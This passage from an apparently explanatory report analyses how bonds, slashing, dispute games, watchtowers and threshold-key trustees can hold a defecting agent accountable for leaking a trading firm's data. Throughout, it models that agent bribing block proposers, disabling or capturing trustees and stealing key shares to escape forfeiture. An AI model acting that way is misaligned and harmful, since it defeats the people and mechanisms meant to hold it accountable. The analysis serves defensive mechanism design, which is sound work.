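The trading firm is in a much stronger position if its proof fits into one transaction. The agent gains $4 million by defecting, so it won't spend more than that on bribes. With N equal to 1, the agent must match the firm's offer in every block of the window. The firm can therefore defeat the agent with about $80 if the window is a week, or about $13,300 if it is one hour (300 blocks). Splitting the same case into 60 moves would multiply the budget needed for the week by about 60.

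These budgets may be too low in practice. The model leaves out Ethereum's base fee, which rises quickly when blocks are full and has an unclear effect on a strategy that mixes bribery and congestion. An attacker could also force the defender to make more moves by opening several disputes at once, though each requires a large deposit. Whoever holds the budget must also be awake, connected and willing to spend it.

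### Several proposers and inclusion lists

If several parties can each put a transaction into a block, an attacker has to bribe all of them to keep it out. In the bidding model, the defender wins a block when at least one of m proposers includes its transaction. The attacker then needs almost m times the budget to win with high probability, so the defender needs only about 1/m of its earlier budget. With 16 proposers, Arbitrum's defender would need roughly $750,000 instead of $12 million.

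Ethereum's developers have designed a version of this called fork-choice enforced inclusion lists, or FOCIL. In *EIP-7805*, by Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, the network picks a committee of validators for each slot, and each member publishes a list of transactions it has seen waiting. The builder of the next block must include them, and other validators check the block against the lists they have stored before voting for it. The Ethereum Foundation's *focil-devnet-0 spec* sets the committee at 16 members for the first test network, planned for 31 August 2026.

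A builder may leave out a listed transaction if its block is already full, but keeping blocks full for long is expensive because the base fee rises exponentially. FOCIL also does not help a firm that cannot send its transaction.

FOCIL has strong support but no firm date. The Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 8* (2026) reported that developers had moved it out of Glamsterdam to keep that upgrade small. They made it the main feature of the next upgrade, Hegotá, and in September 2026 the foundation rated it "must-ship", according to The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026).

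Two months later, FOCIL's place in Hegotá was in doubt because some developers wanted to put all their effort into protecting Ethereum against quantum computers, which might one day forge its signatures. At a meeting on 26 November, the researcher Caspar Schwarz-Schilling, a longtime supporter of FOCIL, argued for dropping it from the upgrade for that reason. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported no decision, with a review due about two weeks later.

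Ethereum's *Hegotá* page lists FOCIL as scheduled for that upgrade, with an unconfirmed date of the second quarter of 2027. The Glamsterdam upgrade has to come first, and CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* puts it in late January or early February 2027. Anyone designing a bond today should assume that a single builder can still exclude a transaction from its block.

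### How a cheat can recover its own deposit

Even when a dispute ends correctly and on time, a dishonest proposer may lose much less than its deposit. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows how the proposer can recover most of the deposit through the reward for challengers.

The simplest way for a proposer to reduce its loss is to secretly control a challenger. When an honest challenger disputes its false report, the proposer opens another dispute through the challenger it controls and makes sure the second one finishes first. If the winning challenger receives a share α of the forfeited deposit, the proposer loses only 1 − α of it. Lee finds that α is close to 1 in most rollups. Arbitrum guarantees challengers only 1 percent, though its governing body can award more.

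A proposer without a second account can set up a contract in which challengers bid for the right to finish first and win, and deposit its own money to guarantee the result. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A challenger that loses the auction gets nothing from the dispute, so challengers bid nearly the whole reward, and the proposer receives the payment.

If n challengers value the reward slightly differently, within a range of width μ, the proposer's expected loss is

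(1 − α) × deposit + 2μ/(n + 1)

If the deposit is $1 million, α is 1, and nine challengers' valuations differ by up to $20,000, the proposer expects to lose just $4,000. More competition among challengers reduces the loss further.

Lee probably underestimates how hard the auction would be to fill. He says challengers will join if the winner's expected surplus, μ/(n + 1), exceeds the cost of taking part. But a challenger doesn't know beforehand that it will win. With nine equal bidders, it has one chance in nine, so the range of valuations has to be nine times wider to justify the same cost. The example still works if taking part costs $100, but not if it costs $300. The secret-account method avoids this problem.

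The rollup still rejects the false report in all these cases, so the proposer steals nothing. But it can keep trying cheaply until a day when no honest challenger is watching. Honest challengers also have less reason to watch if somebody else can take their reward.

Lee suggests holding the reward until every dispute over the report has ended, then allocating it by a fixed rule such as who challenged first. Attackers who see an honest challenge on its way could still race to copy it. He also suggests that challengers publish a coded commitment first and reveal it later, which prevents copying but requires extra transactions. Destroying most of the deposit is simpler and works against both methods of attack, as long as the remainder is enough to pay for watching.

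The trading firm faces the same problem if it offers a reward for reporting leaks. An agent could sell the data for $4 million and have an accomplice report the sale. If the reward were 70 percent of the $10 million bond, the two would lose only $3 million of the bond and come out $1 million ahead. The reward has to stay below 60 percent to make this scheme unprofitable.

### Watchtowers for absent victims

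Most of these mechanisms need an honest party to be online. Payment channels, such as those on Bitcoin's Lightning Network, let the victim hire another party to be online instead.

Two parties open a payment channel by locking money under joint control. They then pay each other by signing new divisions of the money, without recording each one on the blockchain. When they agree on a new division, each gives the other a secret tied to the previous one. If either side publishes an old division, the other has a set time, often between a day and two weeks, to use the secret and take everything in the channel.

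Suppose a customer and a shop each lock $500 in a Lightning channel. The customer spends $400, leaving $100, and then publishes the original division to get the full $500 back. If the shop notices in time, the customer loses the remaining $100. If not, the customer gains $400. Cheating is profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 80 percent. If the customer had spent $490, that threshold would be 98 percent, because the customer would have only $10 left to lose. Lightning requires each side to keep a small reserve in the channel so that the penalty never falls to zero.

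A watchtower is a service that watches the blockchain and enforces the penalty while the victim is offline. With each new division of the money, the shop sends the tower an encrypted, signed transaction that penalizes use of the old division. The decryption key comes from the identifier of the outdated transaction, so the tower can read the penalty transaction only if the customer cheats by publishing the outdated one. The tower then publishes the penalty transaction, which pays the shop. The tower never holds the money and can't redirect it.

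The shop can be offline, or even out of business, when the forfeiture takes place, because a watchtower can deliver the penalty for it. The shop can hire several watchtowers, since any one of them can deliver the penalty and none can steal the forfeited money. To avoid the penalty, the customer would have to stop all of them or fill the blocks with other transactions until the deadline passes.

Paying the towers is harder. A tower that earns money only when it catches somebody has no income if deterrence works, so the shop may have to pay it a regular fee. The shop also fixes the main terms of the penalty in advance, so the transaction fee may be too low when many people want space in the same blocks.

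Watchtowers work because the cheat has to publish the evidence against itself on the blockchain. The agent that steals order data doesn't have to publish anything there, so a watchtower couldn't discover the theft. It could still submit a proof that the firm had prepared before going offline.

### What honest parties pay for the delay

Longer waits cost honest parties money. If the owner of a $10 million bond could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, locking the bond for 71 days after the agent's work ends costs the owner about $97,000, compared with about $29,000 for the Cosmos Hub's 21 days. Rollup users who withdraw assets to Ethereum by the ordinary route either wait a week or pay an intermediary to advance the money.

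Waiting can also increase the danger to an honest validator. In October 2026 the wallet company MetaMask began to withdraw 17,000 validators with about 523,000 ETH, worth $1.4 billion, after somebody diverted their rewards. Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* reports that this lengthened the exit queue from three and a half days to almost two weeks. MetaMask gave few details, and the thief may not have had the signing keys. An attacker with the keys could have signed conflicting votes for every validator still in the queue. About 44 million ETH was staked in total, so Ethereum's correlation penalty for all 17,000 validators would be about 3.5 percent of their stake, or $50 million.

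Some researchers want to shorten the queue without giving up its protection. One draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal would replace a limit of 16 exits per epoch with a limit of 50,400 in any two weeks, which is the same average rate. In its example, a group of validators has to wait 8.33 days under the per-epoch limit even though earlier capacity went unused. Under the two-week limit, the group could leave sooner if few others had left recently. That would help honest validators after an emergency, but a defector could also use the spare capacity to leave quickly.

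Liquid staking offers another way around the wait. A staking company gives customers tokens that represent their stake, and customers can sell the tokens at any time while the stake stays locked. This spares an honest owner most of the inconvenience. But a defector could sell its tokens before anyone discovered the breach, and the buyers would then bear the forfeiture. A bond agreement should therefore forbid the owner from selling or borrowing against its claim to the bond, and the contract that holds the bond should pay only the original owner.

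## When a blockchain cannot punish its attacker

A smart contract can take a bond only through a block that the validators finalise, and so can the protocol when it slashes the validators' own stake. Validators who break the rules therefore have a vote on their own punishment. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, contrast this with a secured loan, where the bank seizes the collateral. They conclude that a large enough group of validators can escape slashing however much stake it has at risk. Their model is idealised, and the group needs more power to escape slashing than to finalise two conflicting histories.

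*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) calculates how large an attacker can be before punishment fails. It studies consistency violations, in which honest participants accept conflicting histories as final. An attacker could use such a violation to spend the same money twice, or to forfeit its bond in one history and recover it in the other.

### Punishment that spares everyone else

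Budish and colleagues call an attack cheap if the attacker's investment in the network survives intact, and "expensive due to collapse" if honest holders suffer along with the attacker. A protocol is "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse", or EAAC, if it meets two conditions:

- Honest holders can always recover what they invested.
- After any consistency violation, the attacker loses part of its investment for good.

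The definition holds the price of the coins fixed, so a crash cannot count as punishment.

Bitcoin's defences against an attacker with most of the computing power work only through a collapse in the value of its coins or its mining chips. Its inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, argued that such an attacker would not want to destroy the value of its own coins, but Budish and colleagues find little evidence that double spending crashes a currency's price. Users could also change the puzzle that mining chips solve, but this would make every honest miner's chips worthless along with the attacker's, so users might hesitate.

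Without punishment, an attack can cost very little. Suppose a small blockchain has $60 million staked, and an agent borrows another $30 million at 5 percent a year to stake, giving it a third of the new total. Holding that stake for ten days costs about $41,000. An agent with a $10 million bond on the same blockchain might pay that to save the bond. If slashing takes the borrowed stake, the attack costs the agent $30 million.

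An EAAC protocol may not deter attacks, because the definition does not count what the attacker earns elsewhere, for example by betting that the coin's price will fall. A protocol that takes $30 million from an attacker can be EAAC even if the attacker earned $50 million from the attack.

Whether a protocol can be EAAC depends on whether all honest participants stay online and whether their messages arrive within a known time limit.

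| Honest participants | Message delays | Attacker's share | Can a protocol be EAAC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May be offline | Known limit | Half | No |
| Always active | No known limit | One-third | No |
| Always active | Known limit | Less than two-thirds | Yes, using slashing |
| Always active | Known limit | Two-thirds | No |

The entries for one-third and two-thirds assume that the network must keep running when just under a third of the stake fails or misbehaves.

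### Two groups that a latecomer cannot tell apart

Some blockchains, including Bitcoin, keep confirming transactions even if most participants disappear. Budish and colleagues show that no such network can single out an attacker with half the resources. Divide the participants into two equal groups, East and West:

1. If only East is online, it must confirm transactions by itself, because the network has to keep running. The same is true of West.
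2. In the first scenario, West is honest and East is the attacker. East ignores West and privately builds the history it would have built if West had been offline. Meanwhile West confirms conflicting transactions.
3. East then publishes its whole history at once.
4. In the second scenario the roles are reversed. East is honest, and West builds its history in private before publishing it.

After publication, everyone holds the same messages in both scenarios. A rule that takes East's stake in the first scenario also takes it in the second, where East is honest. West's members may remember that East was silent, but they cannot prove it to a latecomer.

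The argument fails if every honest stakeholder can be assumed to be active, because East could not then confirm anything without West. Budish and colleagues see Ethereum's inactivity leak, which penalises inactive validators, as a way of enforcing that assumption.

### Two honest groups kept apart

If messages can be delayed without any known limit, an attacker needs only a third of the stake, even when every honest stakeholder is online. Give East, West and the attacker a third each, with East and West both honest:

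1. Messages between East and West stop arriving, but the attacker can still communicate with both.
2. The attacker behaves normally towards East while pretending that it has heard nothing from West. East and the attacker hold two-thirds of the stake between them. As far as East can tell, West has failed, so East has to carry on.
3. The attacker does the same with West, which confirms a conflicting history.
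4. In both histories, the attacker withdraws its stake and sells it.
5. The connection returns. East and West now have proof of the attacker's guilt, but it has no stake left in either history.

Even a collapse in the coin's price would not hurt the attacker, because it has already sold.

A known limit on delays does not help if the attacker can withdraw its money before that limit is reached. If an attacker can keep East and West apart for ten days, a five-day unbonding period does not protect them. Budish and colleagues think this justifies Ethereum's long withdrawal delays.

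### Three requirements for slashing

When delays have a known limit and honest stakeholders stay active, Budish and colleagues show that a protocol can punish any attacker with less than two-thirds of the stake. It has to meet three requirements:

- Every consistency violation must produce proof of who caused it.
- The proof must reach honest participants before the attacker can withdraw.
- Honest participants must then agree on a new state of the blockchain in which the attacker has lost its stake.

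The protocol, a modified version of Tendermint, uses two time limits. The first, Δ, is the usual delay of a second or so, and it sets the protocol's speed in normal operation. The second, Δ*, is the longest that honest participants would need to reach each other by any means, including telephone calls, during an attack. It could be days or weeks.

Conflicting signed votes prove guilt, as they do on Ethereum. The protocol keeps departing stake locked for an extra epoch, which lasts longer than 2Δ*, so that the proof has time to arrive. (An epoch here is a period with a fixed set of validators, not Ethereum's 6.4 minutes.) If Δ* is one week, the stake stays locked for more than two weeks.

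The lock on stake is not enough if the attacker can withhold the evidence, as it can in standard Tendermint. Tendermint validators vote on each block in two rounds. Suppose a block receives some honest votes in the second round but not enough to become final. The attacker withholds its own votes, lets the network finalise a conflicting block, and withdraws its stake. It then releases the missing votes, which make the first block final too. The proof of guilt appears only after the stake has been withdrawn.

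Budish and colleagues add a third round to prevent this. An honest validator votes in the third round only after seeing a complete set of second-round votes. No block can become final without at least one honest vote, so the attacker can no longer keep that evidence to itself. All active honest participants have the full proof within 2Δ* of the first of them entering the next epoch.

The last requirement is hard to meet because proof of guilt doesn't determine which transactions survive. Validators can't settle this with another ordinary vote. An attacker with five-ninths of the stake loses three-ninths to slashing and keeps two-ninths, which is a third of the remaining stake and enough to block the vote.

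The protocol instead uses a slower method that Dolev and Strong published in 1983. A leader proposes a new starting block containing the proofs of guilt. The validators sign the proposal and pass it on over enough rounds to ensure that all honest validators have received the same proposals. If the leader has sent conflicting proposals, the honest validators discover this and move on to another leader. Honest validators hold more than half of the stake left after slashing, so their signatures can approve the result.

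Each attempt takes about as many rounds as there are validators, and each round lasts Δ*. With 100 validators and a Δ* of one day, an attempt would take more than three months. Budish and colleagues chose this method for its simplicity and left faster ones to later work.

The attacker may also keep part of its stake, because it can cause the violation with only a third of the network's total stake and use the rest honestly. If the network has $90 million staked and the attacker holds half, slashing may take $30 million and leave the attacker with $15 million.

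### Why the limit is two-thirds

An attacker with two-thirds of the stake can finalise blocks without any honest votes. It can build a second history in private, withdraw its stake in the public one, and then publish the private history. Honest participants then receive proof of the attack too late to destroy the stake. Budish and colleagues credit this formal limit to *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (Tas, Tse and colleagues, 2022).

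A network can raise the limit by requiring more votes for each block. If it requires four-fifths, it can punish attackers with any share below four-fifths, and each violation exposes at least three-fifths of the stake to slashing. But the higher requirement also makes the network easier to stall. A fifth of the stake can now stop it by not voting, where it previously took a third, and a stalled network cannot collect a bond.

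Tas and colleagues also proved that no proof-of-stake blockchain can guarantee slashing without an external source of trust. *Babylon* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, states that such a network cannot guarantee both slashing and continued operation. The positive result of Budish and colleagues is consistent with this because they assume that the attacker's share stays below two-thirds and that honest validators stay honest after they leave. Tas and colleagues also allow for long-range attacks that use the old keys of departed validators.

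One outside source of trust is a second blockchain. In *Bitcoin Staking* (2024), by Dong, Tse and colleagues, validators secure one network with bitcoin that stays locked on Bitcoin. Their signatures are designed so that if a validator signs two different blocks at the same height, anyone can calculate its private key and use it to submit a transaction that destroys the locked bitcoin. Any violation destroys at least a third of the stake, however many validators took part, because the validators do not control the blockchain that holds it.

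Several of the authors work for Babylon Labs, which develops the system, so they have an interest in its success. In April 2026 its network had more than 58,000 bitcoin staked, worth about $4 billion. The guarantee holds only if Bitcoin is secure. It also currently requires at least one honest member on a committee, because Bitcoin's rules cannot force confiscated coins to go to an address that nobody can spend from.

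If validators help the agent recover a bond, punishing them does not restore it. The trading firm can apply the same idea directly by keeping the $10 million bond on a blockchain where the agent and its allies hold little stake.

### Recovering from more than one violation

*Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) presents a faster recovery procedure that a network can run repeatedly. When honest validators discover conflicting histories, they stop and exchange signed copies of what they had accepted. They agree on a common history and on which validators to expel, then restart without them. If Δ* holds, the expected duration of recovery is a fixed multiple of Δ*, regardless of the number of validators.

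Each recovery makes the next attack harder. The attacker loses a third of all stake in the first violation. To cause a second, the attacker needs a third of the remaining two-thirds, which is 2/9 of the original total. An attacker with less than 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9 of the original stake can therefore cause at most one violation. An attacker with between 5/9 and 2/3 can cause two but not three.

Recovery can also undo transactions that were supposed to be final. The procedure preserves everything that honest validators had accepted for at least 2Δ*, but it may erase transactions accepted more recently. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that some rollback is unavoidable, and that without a limit on delays, there is no guaranteed limit on how far back it might go.

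If Δ* is one week and the trading firm collects its bond three days before an attack, recovery could put the $10 million back in the contract. The firm should keep its proof of the breach for at least two weeks after being paid, in case it has to claim again. *From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2025) uses a similar recovery procedure and makes each epoch long enough for the next set of validators to receive the conflicting signatures and slash the culprits.

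### Proving who stalled the network

An attacker with more than a third of the stake can also block a forfeiture by refusing to vote, which leaves no conflicting signatures to punish it for. A vote might be missing because of a network fault, which is one reason Budish and colleagues left stalling out of their analysis.

*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu, Roughgarden and Zanolini, 2025) shows that a network can prove who stalled it only if the attacker controls less than half of the validators and the network is unreliable less than half of the time.

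The method has validators accuse each other whenever a voting period ends without progress. When messages arrive on time, no honest validator accuses another honest one. Honest validators are the majority, so a majority can accuse an honest validator only when the network is unreliable. If a majority accuses the same validator in more than half of the periods, at least one of those periods must have been reliable, so the validator is guilty. The full method first discards some periods in which the pattern of accusations looks wrong, so that it always finds at least one culprit.

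The method may not identify every attacker. If a network of 300 validators is designed to handle up to 120 attackers, and messages are unreliable a third of the time, the method can identify about 80 attackers. Once attackers make up half of the validators, they can accuse honest validators as convincingly as honest validators can accuse them.

A bond contract's deadlines may keep running while the network is stalled. If the contract releases the bond on a calendar date and the network halts for the week before, the agent may be able to withdraw in the first block after the restart. The contract should measure time in blocks, which stop when the network does, or add days after any long interruption.

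### Can users delete the attacker's stake?

Many supporters of proof of stake reply that users can overrule the attacker by installing new software from developers that restarts the blockchain from a point before the attack and deletes the attacker's stake. This is a hard fork, a change of rules that the old software rejects. Chung and Liu-Zhang accept that such outside intervention may be the only effective response to a large enough attacker.

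People can also use evidence that a protocol cannot. In the example of East and West, someone who was online knows which history appeared first and can tell a latecomer. But the latecomer then has to decide whom to believe, and the attacker can produce witnesses too.

A fork succeeds only if several groups make the same choice:

- Developers have to agree on the culprits and write the software.
- The remaining validators have to run it.
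- Exchanges have to decide which version of the coin to trade under the old name.
- Companies that issue dollar-backed tokens have to choose which copy they will redeem, since they cannot pay out on both.

Nobody has the authority to give orders to all of a blockchain's participants. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden designed their recovery procedure partly to avoid this problem. They point out that decisions about whom to expel and which transactions to erase can have large financial consequences. The participants might not accept any outside administrator as legitimate during an attack.

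The best-known precedent is Ethereum's 2016 fork. In June of that year, an attacker took about 3.6 million ETH from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. The fund's rules stopped the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most users adopted a fork that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused, and their version continued as Ethereum Classic.

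Conditions for a fork were favourable in 2016 because the flaw was in one application, the blockchain itself was working, and everyone could see where the money was. If the validators themselves attacked, users would also disagree about which history was real. The 2016 fork took 33 days, which is longer than the fixed withdrawal waits on EigenLayer and the Cosmos Hub, so an attacker could withdraw its stake before a similar fork. A fork can restart the chain from before the withdrawal, but it cannot recover the dollars the attacker received for its coins, so the buyers would bear the loss.

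The people involved would have to coordinate through chat services, video calls, code repositories and news sites. An attacker could take these offline, impersonate a well-known developer or circulate a false version of the new software. Tas and colleagues write that in the related practice of relying on trusted people for checkpoints, a small group is an easy target, while a large one takes a long time to agree. They add that a young blockchain may not have a community it can rely on.

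Using a fork to punish a large attacker requires people to order and carry out the forfeiture, a need that slashing was supposed to remove. Those people can be isolated, delayed or deceived, much like the trading firm's staff. If the attacker can keep them from agreeing for longer than Δ*, the guarantees that depend on that limit also fail.

Users also need a strong reason to fork Ethereum. They would probably do it if two conflicting histories threatened everyone's money, but they are unlikely to do it just because one firm failed to collect $10 million. An agent that suppresses only the firm's claim therefore faces a much lower risk of a fork.

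## Dividing the power to collect among several key holders

If one trustee decides whether the agent leaked the trading firm's data and also holds the key that moves the bond, the agent could block forfeiture by targeting only that trustee. The firm and the agent's owner could instead appoint five trustees and let any three of them move the $10 million. This is called k-of-n control, where any action requires at least k of the n key holders.

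### Multisignatures, secret sharing and threshold signatures

In a multisignature arrangement, each of the five trustees has a complete private key. The contract that holds the bond stores the matching public keys and moves the money only after verifying signatures from three trustees.

Secret sharing splits a key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. This protects the key in storage, but someone has to rebuild the key to sign.

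Threshold signatures also use shares of one key. The trustees produce a joint signature from their shares without rebuilding the key, and the blockchain's software checks it like any other signature.

| | Each trustee holds | Full key in one place? | Can outsiders tell who signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multisignature | A complete key | No joint key exists | Yes |
| Secret sharing | A share | Yes, whenever somebody uses it | No |
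| Threshold signature | A share | Not during signing | Usually not |

### Splitting a key with a polynomial

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced the standard way to split a key. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. To require three trustees to recover the key, a dealer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the key and gives each trustee a different point on it.

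The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime number. Suppose the prime is 17, the key is 7, and the dealer randomly picks 4 and 2 as the other coefficients:

f(x) = 7 + 4x + 2x² (mod 17)

Trustees 1 to 5 receive f(1) to f(5), which are 13, 6, 3, 4 and 9. Trustees 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by calculating

3 × 13 − 3 × 6 + 1 × 3 = 24

which leaves a remainder of 7. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which trustees take part. Another trio would use different multipliers and get the same key.

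Two trustees who combine their shares learn nothing about the key. Trustees 1 and 2 can work out that it equals 21 plus the third share, but the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the key could also be any of those numbers. Real keys are far too large to guess.

Shamir imagined a company whose executives each carry a share of its signing key on a magnetic card. A cheque-signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. An agent that controlled the device while it held the rebuilt key could copy the key and sign later cheques without the cards.

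### Signing without rebuilding the key

Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a method that avoids this weakness. It produces Schnorr signatures, a common type. An ordinary signer with key s picks a one-time random number r and publishes a commitment to it, a value that fixes r without revealing it. The signer then calculates a number c from the commitment, the public key and the message, and completes the signature with

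z = r + c × s

Because s is a sum of the trustees' shares times their multipliers, each trustee can calculate one part of z separately:

1. Each participating trustee picks one-time random numbers and sends commitments to a coordinator. FROST uses two numbers per trustee to block a forgery attack on earlier schemes.
2. The coordinator sends the message and all the commitments to the trustees, who each calculate c.
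3. Each trustee returns its random number plus c × its multiplier × its share.
4. The coordinator adds up the replies and checks the signature against the group's public key.

Continuing the example with one random number each, suppose trustees 1, 2 and 3 pick 4, 9 and 1, and c is 2. Their replies are 14, 7 and 7, which add up to 28 and leave a remainder of 11. A single signer with the key 7 and a random number of 14 (4 + 9 + 1) would also get 14 + 2 × 7 = 28. The random numbers keep the coordinator from learning the shares or the key.

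An agent that captures the coordinator and two trustees still cannot forge a signature. Blocking a signature is easier, because every trustee who starts a signing run has to finish it. If a trustee refuses or sends a bad reply, the coordinator has to start again without that trustee. An additional protocol, ROAST, makes signing robust against such trustees.

FROST also doesn't protect the creation of the key. A dealer who generates the key and hands out the shares has seen all of it, and an agent in the dealer's computer could steal it before the trustees begin work. The trustees can avoid this by generating the key jointly, so that none of them ever has the whole key.

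Key holders also have to know what they are signing. Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check each message before signing it, but this check can fail if the screen displays the message incorrectly, as it did for the signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025.

### Capture and disabling

The agent can defeat the trustees in two ways. If it gains control of k keys by theft or bribery, it can sign the bond back to its owner. If it disables n − k + 1 trustees, fewer than k remain and nobody can collect.

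Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of succeeding against each of the five trustees, independently of the others. The chance that it succeeds against exactly j of them is

(5 choose j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(5 − j)

This gives 0.81 percent for three trustees, 0.045 percent for four and 0.001 percent for all five. An attack on a 3-of-5 arrangement needs at least three, so its chance of success is the sum, about 0.86 percent. The other rules follow in the same way:

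| Rule | Trustees to capture | Capture succeeds | Trustees to disable | Disabling succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.86% | 3 | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

Adding trustees helps if each is more likely than not to withstand the attack. A 5-of-9 arrangement then fails only 0.09 percent of the time in either direction. But if the agent has a 60 percent chance of disabling each trustee, 3-of-5 fails 68 percent of the time and 5-of-9 fails 73 percent of the time, so a single trustee would be safer. The expected forfeiture after a disabling attack is 0.9 × 0.4 × $10 million = $3.6 million with one trustee and about $2.9 million with 3-of-5. All these figures assume that the trustees fail independently, but trustees who use the same software may not.

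### How the default should determine k

The right k depends on what happens to the bond by default. If the bond is released by default and the trustees cannot return it early, the agent benefits from capturing trustees only by keeping them from signing, so the firm should choose a low k. Under a 2-of-5 rule, the agent has to stop four trustees from signing.

If the bond is forfeited unless k trustees approve its release, the agent has to capture that many to get it back. The firm should therefore choose a high k, such as 4 of 5.

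Both 2-of-5 with default release and 4-of-5 with default forfeiture leave the agent a 0.05 percent chance of escaping forfeiture, but they put an honest owner's bond at risk. Under 2-of-5 with default release, a rival that captures two trustees can forfeit the bond. Under 4-of-5 with default forfeiture, the owner loses the bond if two trustees are unavailable for long enough. If each trustee has the same 10 percent chance of being captured or unavailable, both risks are 8.1 percent.

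A majority rule is best if the bond returns to the agent by default and the trustees can also send it anywhere at any time. When k of n trustees must sign, k captured trustees can sign the bond away, and n − k + 1 can block its collection by refusing to sign. The agent needs only the smaller of these two numbers, which for five trustees is highest when k is 3. Shamir likewise recommended n = 2k − 1, so that the key survives the loss of k − 1 shares and stays secret even if an intruder then reads k − 1 of the remaining k.

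A smart contract can also set a different threshold for each action. It might let any two trustees postpone the bond's release by a month but require three to order forfeiture. A mistaken postponement would cost the owner about $42,000 in interest at 5 percent a year. The agent would have to stop four trustees to prevent a justified postponement, and the extra month would give the firm time to replace any trustees the agent had disabled.

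### Refreshing the shares

A bond may last for years, so an agent could steal the shares one at a time. Shamir suggested changing the polynomial frequently while keeping the key the same. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive secret sharing*, proposed an efficient way to renew the shares periodically.

*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), which adapts threshold signing to a quantum-resistant signature, gives the basic steps for refreshing the trustees' shares. Each trustee splits the number zero into random shares and sends one to every other trustee. Everyone then adds their zero-shares to their existing key share. The private and public keys stay the same, so nobody has to move the bond.

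In the example, suppose the refresh adds a combined 5x + x² to the polynomial. The shares change from 13, 6, 3, 4 and 9 to 2, 3, 10, 6 and 8. Trustees 1, 2 and 3 still get the right key, since 3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 10 = 7. An agent that stole the first two shares before the refresh and the third after it would calculate 3 × 13 − 3 × 6 + 10 = 31, which leaves a remainder of 14, the wrong key.

If the agent has a 10 percent chance each month of stealing any particular trustee's share, it has an 86 percent chance of collecting at least three within a year. If the trustees refresh their shares every month, it has to steal three in the same month, and its chance over the year falls to 9.8 percent. This assumes that each refresh coincides with a clean-up that removes the agent from the trustees' computers, because an agent that stays on a computer can read the new share.

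*Pivot* (2026), a design for another shared-key service, notes that one honest contribution is enough to randomise the new polynomial, but honest participants must also erase their old shares. Otherwise, an agent that breaks in later could recover them. The agent could also try to prevent a refresh by slowing the trustees' computers or delaying their messages. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, presents a refresh protocol that tolerates some such attacks.

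### Replacing a trustee

Trustees also die, retire and lose their keys. *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) describes a way for an old committee to pass a secret to a new one. Each old member splits its own share and sends the pieces to the new members, who derive new shares from them. The committee can change its threshold at the same time. The firm should replace a missing trustee promptly, because once fewer than k remain, they can no longer transfer the key.

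Former trustees remain a risk because they may keep their shares. Shamir pointed out that a departing executive's share is gone only when even the executive can't access it, and nobody can verify that. Three former trustees who kept shares of the same polynomial could rebuild the key years later, much as former validators can misuse their old signing keys. With a multisignature, the contract can remove a former trustee's key from its list. A group that uses threshold signatures has to move the bond to a new key to get the same protection.

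### When nobody can tell who signed

A multisignature also shows which trustees signed. If three of them help the agent recover its bond, the firm can sue them or the contract can take deposits they have posted. A trustee may claim that somebody stole the key, but the firm still knows whom to investigate.

A FROST signature looks the same whichever three trustees made it. The coordinator can check each reply during signing, so its log might show who took part. But three colluding trustees can sign without an honest coordinator, and they hold enough points to calculate everyone else's share. In the example, trustees 1, 2 and 3 can work out that the shares of trustees 4 and 5 are 4 and 9, then use those shares to forge a log that implicates those two trustees. To prevent this, each trustee would also have to sign its replies with a separate personal key.

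Anonymity can protect honest trustees, since a defector that doesn't know who took its bond will find it harder to retaliate. Some signature schemes hide the signers from the public but let the holder of a tracing key identify them. Somebody then has to guard that key from the defector, so the firm will usually do better with an ordinary multisignature unless retaliation is a serious danger.

### Multichain's nominally distributed keys

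Multichain ran a bridge between blockchains, locking customers' assets on one and issuing equivalent tokens on another. It protected the locked assets with multi-party computation (MPC), a family of techniques that includes threshold signing. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the Singapore High Court described a customer's claim that Multichain's user agreement promised that the computers running this system were "incapable of one-person control".

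A statement Multichain published in July 2023, which Binance carries in full, contradicted this promise. Chinese police had taken its chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May. The team then found that the operators of the MPC servers had lost their access, and that all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account. Police had also confiscated his computers, phones and hardware wallets. In early June his family got into the account from his home computer, but let the engineers use it only to fix two faulty parts of the bridge.

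On 7 July somebody moved customers' assets to unknown addresses. Zhaojun's sister told the team that the cloud account showed a login from Kunming, China, followed by the transfers. On 9 July she moved more of the assets to addresses she controlled, saying she wanted to preserve them. Police detained her on 13 July, and Multichain shut down.

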